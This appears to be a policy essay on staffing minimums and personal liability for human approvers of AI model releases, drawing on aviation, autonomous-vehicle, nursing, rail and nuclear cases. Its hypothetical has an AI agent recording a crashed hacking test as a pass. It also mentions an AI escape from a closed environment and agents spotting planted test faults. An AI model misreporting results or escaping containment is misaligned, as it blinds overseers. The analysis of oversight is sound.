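Someone who can refuse a model's release can also be blamed for approving it. If the model causes harm, investigators will find the approver's name on the form, even if AI systems prepared all the evidence and executives set the deadline. The prospect of blame may make approvers more careful, but the company may also use them to deflect blame from itself.

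### The nearest operator

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who operate automated systems often take the blame for failures over which they had little control. Automation spreads control among designers, managers and regulators, but responsibility stays with the operator nearest to the accident. Elish compares this operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system's reputation.

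At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back the emergency cooling because they misread what a stuck valve was doing. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. But managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage set off the accident, and had kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

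Elish's other main case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot switched off, and one of the two junior pilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The design made recovery harder because neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. Also, at very steep angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so when a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

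The way regulators certify autopilots partly explains why pilots are blamed for failed handovers. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then fails, this definition leaves only the pilot to blame. An AI law could repeat the mistake if it treated a release as safe once two qualified people had signed. Any later harm would then look like a failure by one of the signers.

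Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, not legal liability. A few chosen cases can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. In one counterexample from the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and its manufacturer took the blame. The technicians could not have known the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had found the fault.

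Blame for flight 447 has also shifted since Elish wrote. On 21 May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). The aviation magazine Airways reported that the court found the companies should have dealt sooner with known risks, including sensor icing and inadequate pilot training. A lower court had acquitted them in 2023 because it found no certain causal link between their errors and the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal. The verdict took 17 years, and the court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, just under €1,000 for each person killed.

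### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. The most thorough account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

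Vasquez had to watch the road and the driving system, keep hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take control in an emergency. The job also included noting unusual events on a tablet. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her previous positions each time it changed the label. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that a crash was imminent. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and not to brake hard at all if a crash had become unavoidable. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests. In Volvo's simulations, that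 system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

Vasquez was looking down at a phone streaming a television show and looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering in time to prevent the crash. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

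It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers weakly, and failing to guard against complacency. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then combined the jobs, which let it run more cars. According to Fortune (2019), other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. The self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

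In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor decided that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The prosecutor's letter gave no further reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (Wamsley, 2019) quotes law professor Bryant Walker Smith, who warned that the letter did not exonerate the company. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

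Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge imposed three years of supervised probation. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the court, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The defence argued that a crash became inevitable once Uber put Vasquez in the car without a second employee.

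Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. She broke a clear company rule by watching television, and looking at the road would probably have saved Herzberg's life. But the people who removed the second operator and disabled the braking also had control over the outcome, and none of them faced charges.

Arizona's rules made it easy to rely on one person. From 1 March 2018, a company that wanted to test a car with nobody inside had to submit a written statement to the state. The same order set no safety requirements beyond existing law for a car with at least one person aboard. A company could therefore avoid the stricter category by using one driver, even a distracted one. A law that exempted AI models from outside testing if two employees had approved them would create the same incentive. But a rule requiring two people in each car would have stopped Uber from cutting the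 second operator, which might have protected both Herzberg and Vasquez.

### An approver with a clean file

Suppose a release approver spends six hours reviewing the evidence for a new model. An AI agent has compiled 400 pages of results and a summary. One test of the model's hacking ability crashed halfway through, but the agent recorded it as a pass, and nothing in the file reveals the error. The approver signs off on the release, and two weeks later criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers.

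The chief executive chose the release date, a manager let the agent compile the evidence, and engineers built a test that could fail silently. An investigator could find the approver's signature in a minute, but would need months to work out how much each of these people contributed to the failure.

Unlike Vasquez, who could have seen Herzberg by looking up, this approver had no visible sign that anything was wrong. The Therac-25 technicians were in a similar position, and they escaped blame. But news of the hospital attack would spread within hours, long before an inquiry found the crashed test, and Elish expects operators to be blamed when an accident becomes famous before anyone has investigated it.

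Better records could make the approver's position worse. A log might show that the approver opened only 150 of the 400 pages, and a prosecutor could emphasize the 250 unopened pages even though the error was not in them. The log should therefore also record what the company refused to provide and how long it allowed for the review.

The company could tell the regulator that it had obtained every required approval, tell the public that an experienced employee had made a mistake, and appoint someone else the next day. For one salary, it would get both the required signature and someone to blame. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of care but not as a complete defence, so the approval would only partly protect the company. Lawmakers could remove most of that protection by stating that an approval never reduces the company's liability.

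### A duty nobody can perform

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article for the digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, explains how a law could set such a person up to fail. Courts in the United States often decide whether someone was negligent with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it skipped a precaution for which

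*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss.

Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 billion of harm, for an expected loss of $5 million. An independent test costing $1 million would catch half of such faults and so save $2.5 million on average. By this formula, a company that skips the test is negligent. The approver could spend another day rereading the agent's summary, at a cost of perhaps $2,000, but this would save nothing because the fault isn't in the summary, so the approver is not negligent for failing to do it.

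A law that requires human oversight can change that result. Companies often use AI because it detects patterns that people can't, so a person may be unable to verify its output at reasonable cost. If the law still makes that person responsible for oversight, a court may infer from the harm that the oversight was inadequate. Htin concludes that regulators who demand a task people can't reliably perform are "effectively mandating a breach of duty".

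This seems right for a duty defined by its result, such as a duty to ensure that a model is safe. It is too strong for a duty defined by steps, because an approver can reliably confirm that every required test is present, open the raw results for a sample of them, and report any refusal to hand over data. Many American courts also excuse people who broke a safety statute despite taking reasonable care. Employers usually have to pay for harm that employees cause through negligence at work, and in the Tempe case Uber reached a settlement. An approver's main risks would therefore be a criminal record, like the one Vasquez got in that case, a regulator's penalty and the loss of their career.

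Htin would put more of the duty on companies. Companies that use AI would have to design the human role around what people can do and train them on the system's failures. After an unexplained harm, courts would presume that the developer was negligent unless it could prove that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. An AI lab that uses its own models would have both duties. The proof is the weak point, because an AI system can quickly produce a complete set of compliance documents, whether or not anyone has acted on them.

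### Liability as a reason to ask

Some personal liability may still be useful. The threat of a penalty could give approvers, who don't share a captain's physical danger, a personal reason to demand the raw data and more time.

A modest fine would probably not do this. Suppose 1 release in 200 has a serious fault that the approver should have found, and regulators punish one such case in five with a fine of £80,000. The expected cost of a careless signature is then

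£80,000 × 1/200 × 1/5 = £80

An approver could lose far more by annoying the chief executive than from a light penalty for a wrong approval. A ban from the industry or a prison sentence would deter more strongly, but an approver who risks prison for a wrong approval and nothing for a wrong refusal will tend to refuse too often. Good candidates might also turn the job down, leaving it to people who don't understand the risk.

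### Blaming people with power over the system

Britain's Senior Managers Regime places responsibility higher up the organisation. After the financial crisis of 2008, a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Since March 2016, regulators have had to approve the people in a bank's most senior roles, and each of them has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban that manager only if they show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament had first planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

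The case closest to a human approving an AI's work is that of TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018 and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to get enough assurance that the supplier running the new system was ready. They blamed someone senior enough to demand better evidence, rather than the nearest operator. An executive who accepts an AI agent's assurance that a model is ready would be in a similar position.

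In 2018 regulators also used their powers over senior managers to fine Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Staley kept his job until 2021, which suggests that a fine alone may not restrain the leader of a large company.

The evidence that the regime changes behaviour is encouraging but weak. In a December 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, the great majority of surveyed firms reported a positive effect on behaviour. However, those firms were describing their own conduct to their regulator. The regime's effect is also hard to isolate because Britain introduced it alongside many other banking reforms. Regulators have fined few senior managers under it.

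### Shielding the user

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person in the driver's seat is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is in control. They can lose this protection if the car signals them to take over and they fail to do so within the time allowed. They also remain responsible for matters such as insurance.

Every authorised car must have a company responsible for how it drives, according to the law firm SHMA. A car that can travel without anyone ready to take over also needs a licensed operator to oversee it. Penalties for companies range from fines to losing authorisation, according to Ashfords, another law firm. False safety information can lead to criminal liability if it results in death or serious injury.

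Nobody yet knows whether this will make companies more careful, because the government does not expect the whole Act to be in force until the second half of 2027. The Act probably would not have protected Vasquez, because it counts a car as self-driving only if the car can travel safely without a person watching and ready to step in, and Uber's test car needed such a person.

An AI approver is more like Vasquez than like the protected user, because the approver's whole job is to check. Full immunity would therefore remove a reason to do the job properly. But the Act's starting point, that the company answers for what its system does, is worth copying.

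### Dividing the blame

A staffing law could combine the two British approaches. The company would be liable for harm whether or not anyone had signed. A named executive would have to give approvers enough time, information and colleagues, and would face penalties for failing to take reasonable steps to do so. Approvers would be liable only for things within their control.

| What happened | Who would answer for it, besides the company |
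|---|---|
| The approver signed without opening the evidence | The approver |
| The approver noticed that a required test was missing and signed anyway | The approver, and anyone who pressed for the signature |
| The company allowed two hours for a review that needed 20 | The named executive |
| An AI agent recorded a failed test as a pass | The named executive, if reasonable checks would have caught it |
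| Nobody could reasonably have found the fault | No individual |

In the hospital example, the approver would be safe, and the inquiry would turn to why nobody had checked the agent's work.

The company's share of the liability would have to be large. A penalty like the one for flight 447 would be negligible for a firm that spends billions on computing. Uber's response to the Tempe crash suggests that losing permission to operate can have a faster effect. Uber stopped its road tests the next day, and Arizona suspended its permission a week later. The NTSB found that by the time Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it had put two people back in each car, installed cameras that sounded an alert when the driver looked away, created a safety department, and switched Volvo's emergency braking back on. Uber made these changes within nine months, while the case against Vasquez took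 more than five years. The threat of prosecution may have helped, since prosecutors didn't decide against charging the company until March 2019.

Limiting an approver's liability to deliberate or careless acts would also protect the approver's independence. If the chief executive asked an engineer to approve a secret change, the engineer could refuse because signing would be a crime, which is easier to say than that it would be wrong. But if honest mistakes were crimes too, almost every experienced approver would have signed something they could be prosecuted for. The company would hold the records, and the chief executive could use them to pressure the approver into signing.

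## What staffing minimums have achieved and what they cost

Protecting the people in these posts is only worthwhile if the posts do some good. No AI developer has worked under a staffing minimum, so the evidence has to come from other fields. The best evidence comes from hospitals, because they record every death and, in some places, had to add nurses by a known date.

### Five patients per nurse

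In 2004, California became the first American state to limit how many patients a hospital may assign to each nurse. A nurse may have at most two patients in intensive care, three in labour and delivery, four on a children's ward, five on a general medical or surgical ward, and six on a psychiatric ward. A hospital therefore needs more nurses as its workload grows.

*Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2010) used survey answers from 22,336 hospital nurses to compare California with New Jersey and Pennsylvania, which had no nurse staffing mandate. On medical and surgical wards, nurses cared for an average of 4.8 patients in California, 6.8 in New Jersey and 6.5 in Pennsylvania.

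The researchers also studied the records of 1.1 million surgical patients. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 13% higher odds of dying within 30 days in California, 10% in New Jersey and 6% in Pennsylvania. From these figures, they estimated that with California's staffing levels, New Jersey would have had 13.9% fewer surgical deaths and Pennsylvania 10.6% fewer.

*The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2010) followed California hospitals from 2000 to 2006. When the law passed, some already met its limit of five patients per nurse, while 53 averaged more than six. If the law saved lives, the hospitals that had to add nurses should have improved more than the others.

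Those hospitals added nurses, although the state could not fine violators and could only demand a plan for correcting violations. The researchers then looked at how often patients died after developing a complication such as pneumonia or sepsis, which good nursing should catch early. This death rate fell by similar amounts in every group of hospitals, including those that had barely changed their staffing, so the researchers found no evidence that the law had made patients safer.

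Queensland, in Australia, introduced minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in selected hospitals in 2016. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 that had similar patients but no minimum. Over two years, the odds of death fell by 11% in the hospitals with minimum ratios and rose by 7% in the others, though the rise could be chance. Patients in the hospitals with minimum ratios also went home sooner, and fewer were readmitted than the trend in the other hospitals would suggest. The researchers estimated that the shorter stays and avoided readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost.

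### Why the studies disagree

A hospital with more nurses may also have better equipment and better managers. Aiken and colleagues adjusted for hospital size, technology and teaching status, but they acknowledged that a comparison at a single point in time cannot establish what caused the difference in deaths. Cook and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing each hospital with its own past. They too found more deaths where nurses had more patients when they simply compared hospitals with each other, but the link disappeared when they followed changes over time.

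Their result doesn't rule out a benefit from extra nurses. In their simple comparison, one more patient per nurse was associated with about 2% more deaths among patients with complications, an effect that would be easy to miss. They also took staffing figures from hospital accounts, which include hours nurses spend on teaching and administration. Aiken and colleagues instead asked nurses how many patients they had on their last shift, which is closer to what a patient experiences.

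The way hospitals complied may also explain part of the disagreement. *The Labor Market Effects of California's Minimum Nurse Staffing Law* (2013) found that nurse-to-patient ratios rose substantially on medical and surgical wards but the total number of hospital nurses and their hours did not change, so hospitals may have moved nurses from other units. About a third of the Californian nurses whom Aiken and colleagues surveyed reported less help from unlicensed assistants, and 27% reported fewer support services, such as cleaners and clerks. Nurses who had fewer patients but did more of the cleaning would have gained little time for care.

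An AI company could comply in the same way, by moving its best security engineers into the required posts and leaving their old teams short-staffed. A regulator who counted only the required posts would see full compliance.

The Queensland study has the strongest design of the three because it compares hospitals before and after the minimum took effect and also includes hospitals that had no minimum. But the hospitals were not assigned at random, and Queensland's health department helped fund the research. The change in staffing also probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. One fewer patient per nurse was associated with a 7% fall in the odds of death. At that rate, explaining the whole 11% fall would require about 1.6 fewer patients per nurse, which is probably more than the law achieved.

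The studies suggest that minimums raise staffing where they apply, and that more nurses probably save some lives. Cook and colleagues suggest that extra nurses may help only alongside other things a good hospital does. Similarly, a second approver at an AI company is likely to help only if they also have enough time and the raw test results.

Cook and colleagues also found that counts of problems can mislead. Hospitals with the most nurses per patient reported more bedsores each year, even as their patients became less likely to die of complications. The most likely explanation was that attentive nurses were recording more of the sores, so the researchers stopped using the measure. Similarly, if approvers at an AI company reported twice as many faults as the year before, the models might be worse or the approvers might be better. Testing the approvers with planted faults would help the company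 tell which.

### A minimum that never took effect

In May 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs America's main public health insurance programmes, issued *Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2024). The rule required nursing homes to provide 3.48 hours of nursing per resident each day, including at least 0.55 hours from registered nurses, who have the most training, and at least 2.45 from nurse aides. A registered nurse also had to be on site at all times.

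A home with 100 residents would have needed 348 hours of nursing a day, or about 44 eight-hour shifts. Registered nurses would have had to fill about seven of these and aides about 31.

More than 79% of homes would have had to add staff. The biggest gap was in aides. In May 2024, only 30% of homes met the minimum for them, according to ASPE, the health department's policy research office. The administration estimated the cost at $43 billion over ten years, before any exemptions (Politico Pro, *80 percent of nursing homes must add staff under new rule*). That averages $4.3 billion a year, about 2.4% of the yearly revenue CMS estimated for the affected industries. Two industry analyses put the eventual cost at around $7 billion a year, partly because they used higher wages. Some critics who wanted a stricter rule thought homes could easily afford a minimum of 4.2 hours.

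CMS gave urban nursing homes up to three years to comply with its staffing minimum and rural homes up to five. It also offered exemptions to homes in areas with few nurses if they could show they were trying to recruit. But federal courts in Texas and Iowa struck down the rule's main requirements in 2025. The Texas court held that CMS had exceeded its authority, citing the doctrine that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of major importance. In July 2025, Congress barred CMS from enforcing the minimum until the end of September 2034.

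The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) then repealed its minimum staffing rule for nursing homes. CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) argued that rural and tribal homes could not find enough nurses and might close. Since February 2026, federal rules have again required a registered nurse for eight consecutive hours a day and enough nursing to meet residents' needs.

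Opponents' best arguments were the nurse shortage and the expense, but the facts about both had changed little since 2024. CMS estimated then that homes needed about 16,000 more registered nurses, roughly 0.5% of the national total, and it designed the exemptions for the places where recruitment was hardest. The new administration weighed those problems differently. Because the rule never took effect, nobody can say whether it would have helped residents or forced homes to close.

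California's hospital staffing minimum was easier to keep in place. More than half of the hospitals already met it when the law passed, and because the legislature had ordered it, a court could not easily find that an agency had overreached. An AI minimum would probably last longer if Congress wrote it into a statute and set it close to what careful developers already do. A minimum of ten people at each of ten developers would require only 100 people. However, few candidates could judge a change to a training reward, and many of them already do safety research that someone else would have to take over.

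### Train crews and the charge of protecting jobs

The average crew of an American train shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. Today an engineer usually drives, while a conductor manages the train, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Some railroads now use one-person crews.

In July 2013, a crude oil train with a one-person crew derailed in the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety in the United States, proposed a two-person minimum in 2016 and dropped it in 2019. The FRA said its accident data did "not establish that one-person operations are less safe". It also tried to block states from setting their own minimums.

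A federal appeals court overturned that decision in 2021, partly because the FRA had not addressed the safety concerns most commenters raised. The court considered the withdrawal to be in effect a nationwide one-person rule, because it would have removed state minimums without replacing them. A federal AI law that overrode state minimums without setting its own would also leave no minimum in place.

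The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) adopted a two-person crew rule in 2024, and railroads and their trade groups sued. A divided Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule on 11 August 2026 in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. FRA*. The Trump administration had defended the rule, and the engineers' union, BLET, thanked it for doing so.

The rule has many exceptions. It exempts some tourist and passenger trains. Small and mid-sized railroads can keep one-person operations that are at least two years old, or start new ones without hazardous cargo, if they notify the FRA and meet certain safety conditions. One condition is an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm if the engineer stops responding and brakes the train if there is still no response. The largest railroads need permission, as does any railroad that wants to start carrying hazardous cargo with one person. They must submit a risk assessment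 and show that their plan is "as safe or safer" than a crew of two. The FRA normally decides within 120 days, after the public has had 60 days to comment.

Critics say such a rule protects jobs under the pretense of protecting people. The National Taxpayers Union, whose foundation supported the railroads in court, argues in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that one-person crews have operated safely and that no substantial data show a need for two. The unions that support the rule represent the workers whose jobs it protects, as pilots' unions do in aviation. The court's ruling doesn't refute the critics, because the judges had to decide only whether the FRA had acted lawfully and reasonably, not whether two people are safer than one.

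A clean safety record proves little when accidents are rare. Suppose trains with two people have one serious accident per million trips, and trains with one person have two. A railroad that ran 100,000 trips with one person would still have an 82% chance of no serious accident, compared with 90% if it used two. The second person could therefore halve the risk without the railroad's accident data showing it. The railroads argued that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) should have collected more accident data before issuing its two-person crew rule. According to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*, the court found that the safety board whose advice the railroads cited had never urged the FRA to wait.

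The FRA's rule also lets a railroad drop the second crew member if it can prove this is safe. A rule meant only to preserve jobs would have no reason to allow that. Railroads that get permission must report their safety data every year, so the evidence missing in 2019 should accumulate. But the exemptions for small railroads are harder to defend on safety grounds, since a lone engineer on a small railroad can fall ill as easily as one on a large railroad.

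A staffing minimum for AI companies would also be accused of being a way to protect jobs, and how plausible that is would depend on the minimum's size. Ten required posts at a company with 5,000 employees would protect 0.2% of its jobs, so saving jobs would be an unlikely motive. A law that required people to review every change could protect hundreds of jobs, and employees who supported it would have a much larger personal stake.

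### A day's wait

Suppose an AI company spends $10 billion a year on computing and $1 million a year on each approver, including shares. Ten approvers would cost $10 million a year, which the company spends on computing in about nine hours. Even a hundred approvers would cost only 1% as much as computing.

Waiting for approval can cost far more than employing the approvers. If a halted job left all those computers idle until the company got permission to restart, each day would cost about $27 million, nearly three times the approvers' annual pay. Usually the company could give the computers other work, but the lost time would be harder to make up if each piece of research depended on the previous result.

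The damage depends on how long the wait is compared with the work itself:

slowdown = (time the step takes + time spent waiting) / time the step takes

| Step that needs approval | Time it takes | Slowdown with a one-hour wait | Slowdown with a one-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | 20 minutes | 4 times | 73 times |
| Overnight test of a new reward | 12 hours | 1.08 times | 3 times |
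| Large training run | 90 days | Practically none | 1.01 times |

An agent that runs one 20-minute experiment after another can finish 72 a day. If a person had to approve each one and took a day to reply, the agent would finish about one a day. It could work on other questions while it waited, but it would learn much more slowly about any one of them. The company would be under great pressure to cut the approval time to a few seconds, and the approvers would end up approving experiments without really reviewing them.

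A rule limited to large decisions would cause much less delay. Suppose a company produces four models a year, makes five such decisions for each model, and waits a day for approval of each one. It would lose at most 20 days a year, and fewer if the approvers read the evidence while the last tests were still running. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for each significantly stronger model.

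Changes to rewards are the difficult case because there are many of them and they can do great harm. The law could let agents try changes freely on small models in a closed environment and require human approval only before a change goes into a model the company intends to use. If 2,000 experiments produced ten changes worth keeping, two people could study those ten properly. The safety of the experiments would then depend on the closed environment being secure. Human approval of finished changes would not have prevented the July 2026 escape from a closed environment at OpenAI.

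The law would also need a minimum size below which it doesn't apply, since ten required people would be half the staff of a 20-person start-up. The rail rule is less strict for smaller railroads, and an AI law could similarly exempt developers whose models are far less capable than the leading ones. Developers whose models could do severe harm should be covered no matter how few employees they have.

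### Rivals without the rule

A company in a close race may still find twenty days a year too much. If it adopted the minimum alone, rivals could release their models sooner and win its customers, and its leaders might then drop the minimum.

A law that applied to every leading developer in a country would remove most of this disadvantage, because the review would delay all of them by about the same amount. But a company that released small updates every week would need more approvals than one that released a large model twice a year, so some developers would still lobby for a definition of "release" that suited them.

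A staffing minimum would leave AI developers abroad with an advantage over the companies it covers. The crew rule has a similar effect on American railroads, because it doesn't apply to trucks, which can carry much of the same freight with one driver. A government could require every company that sells AI in its market to meet the same minimum, but that would not cover a foreign developer that served only its own country or its own army.

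How much this matters depends on the rule. Suppose a country's developers are six months ahead of their foreign rivals, who keep up their pace. A rule that delayed them by 20 days a year would use up that lead in about nine years. A rule that made every small experiment wait a day could use it up within the first year. Competition is therefore a strong argument against requiring approval for every change, but a much weaker one against requiring it for a few large decisions, at least while the lead is measured in months. If the lead were only two or three weeks, even the narrow rule could lose the country first place within a year, and its government would have more reason to seek an agreement with the other side before adopting the rule.

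Some required posts might also protect the lead over foreign rivals. A rival that stole the best model's weights would immediately catch up by six months. Two-person control makes that theft harder, and it need not delay ordinary research if the company prepares its programs and approvals in advance.

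## How a regulator could check the posts, and what might replace them

On 24 March 1987, the NRC received a report that operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping in the control room. The company had filled its required posts, but the people in them were not always doing the job. A staffing minimum at an AI company could fail the same way if staff approved work without reviewing it, which is harder to spot than sleeping.

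NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reports that investigators found operators and shift supervisors had at times slept or neglected their duties over at least five months, especially between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. On at least two occasions, three of the four people running the plant were asleep at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Stello (1988) told the commissioners in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that some operators played video games and that operators at times left the control room area unattended. Managers either knew and tolerated this or should have known.

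The report came from an anonymous plant worker, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). An NRC inspector had already found an operator who seemed to be asleep, but the operator claimed to have been faking sleep to fool the inspector. In June 1986 the agency fined the company $200,000 after a series of errors that it said showed a "generally complacent attitude". In February 1987, six weeks before the report, the NRC penalised the company over the firing of an employee who had engaged in legally protected activities, so the worker who made the report had good reason to stay anonymous.

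A week after the tip, the NRC ordered the company to shut down the one reactor still running within 36 hours. Both reactors stayed shut for about two years. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million, its largest fine up to then, and fined 33 present or former operators between $500 and $1,000 each. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed* that the NRC had never fined individual operators before. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, or 200 times its fine.

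Twenty years later, security guards at the same plant slept on duty. The NRC received a written warning and passed it to the plant's owner, which could not confirm it. A guard then filmed colleagues asleep. The NRC did not shut the plant this time, and issued one of its milder formal findings in February 2008, according to UCS's *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*. A regulator that receives a complaint about a required post at an AI company should therefore conduct its own investigation rather than rely on the company's.

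Both cases came to light because a worker spoke up, and an automated company has fewer workers. Suppose each person who knows about a problem has a 2% chance of reporting it in any month. If 40 people know, the chance that at least one reports it within five months is

1 − 0.98<sup>40 × 5</sup> ≈ 98%

If only four people know, the chance is 33%. A regulator of AI companies would need ways to find empty posts without waiting for a tip.

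### Signs of a working post

The simplest check is to measure how long each decision takes. An approver who signs a 400-page release file after four minutes hasn't read it. But a slow signature proves little, because anyone can leave a file open without reading it. If the regulator announced a minimum of two hours, some approvers would wait two hours and sign. The regulator can learn more by comparing times across files, because a careful approver spends longer on difficult proposals, while one who is only waiting for time to pass spends about the same time on all of them.

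Refusals are more informative, provided there are enough decisions. Suppose 5% of proposals have a serious fault and an approver catches half of those, and so refuses 2.5% of all proposals. The chance of no refusals is 60% after 20 decisions but only 8% after 100. An approver who has blocked none of several hundred reward changes is therefore probably not doing the job well, but one who has approved 20 releases in a row may be.

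A low refusal rate can also mean that engineers have stopped submitting bad proposals because they know someone will read them. The regulator should therefore also count cases where the approver changed the outcome, such as by asking for another test before a proposal went ahead. Companies could inflate both counts by submitting weak proposals for their approvers to reject. If the regulator expected a certain refusal rate, approvers might turn down harmless changes to reach it. An inspector would have to read a sample of the refusals to see whether they concerned anything important.

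Unannounced interviews are harder to prepare for. An inspector could pick one of last week's decisions at random and ask the approver to explain, without consulting the file, which evidence mattered and what would have changed the verdict. The inspector could then ask the engineer who made the proposal the same questions. A company could still coach its approvers or warn them that an inspector was coming. NRC rules forbid nuclear plants to announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to, and an AI law would need the same rule because a warning can reach a whole office in seconds.

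### Planted faults

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with planted threats. Software adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray picture of an ordinary bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test. Undercover testers also try to carry mock weapons through checkpoints. In June 2015, ABC News reported that testers from the Department of Homeland Security had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts at American airports. The checkpoints had staff and equipment, so a regulator who only counted screeners would have missed the problem.

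Planted threats may also improve the performance they measure. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of bags (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005). The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Frequent planted faults could help keep an approver alert, but they would also make the approver look better than someone who meets a real fault once a year. Testing often enough to keep people attentive would be worthwhile, as long as it continued all year and not only during an audit.

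A regulator can identify an empty post with few tests. Suppose a conscientious approver catches 80% of planted faults and a rubber stamp catches 10%. If each faces ten planted faults and must catch at least five to pass, the conscientious approver passes 99% of the time and the rubber stamp 0.2% of the time. In the earlier example, showing that an AI reviewer is as good as two careful people took at least 149 tests because the regulator was looking for a much smaller difference.

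The company might learn which faults are planted. An AI agent that prepares the files could recognise an artificial case and flag it, or the approver's AI assistant could catch the fault, and then the score would measure the assistant rather than the approver. To prevent this, an outside body could write the cases and submit them through ordinary engineers' accounts, and approvers could handle some of them without AI. The system would also have to block any planted change that an approver let through, so that the test could not damage a real model.

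A planted fault tests whether an approver notices a problem. To test whether the approver would refuse an order, the regulator could have a senior manager ask for an unrecorded copy of the weights. This test is riskier because its results would show the chief executive which approvers were likely to comply, and the executive could then favour them. The regulator should keep the names confidential and tell the company only how many people passed. Someone who refuses a manager under ordinary conditions might still comply if the company's survival seemed to depend on it.

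### Measures that companies could report

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and how this affects oversight. Four of them would help a regulator check a staffing minimum, though Chan and colleagues did not design them for that. The last column gives their judgement of how sensitive the information is.

| Measure | What it could show about a post | Main weakness | Sensitivity |
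|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How often people adopted an AI recommendation without significant changes | People may understate the AI's role | High |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent reviewing AI output | Time is not the same as mental effort | Low to moderate |
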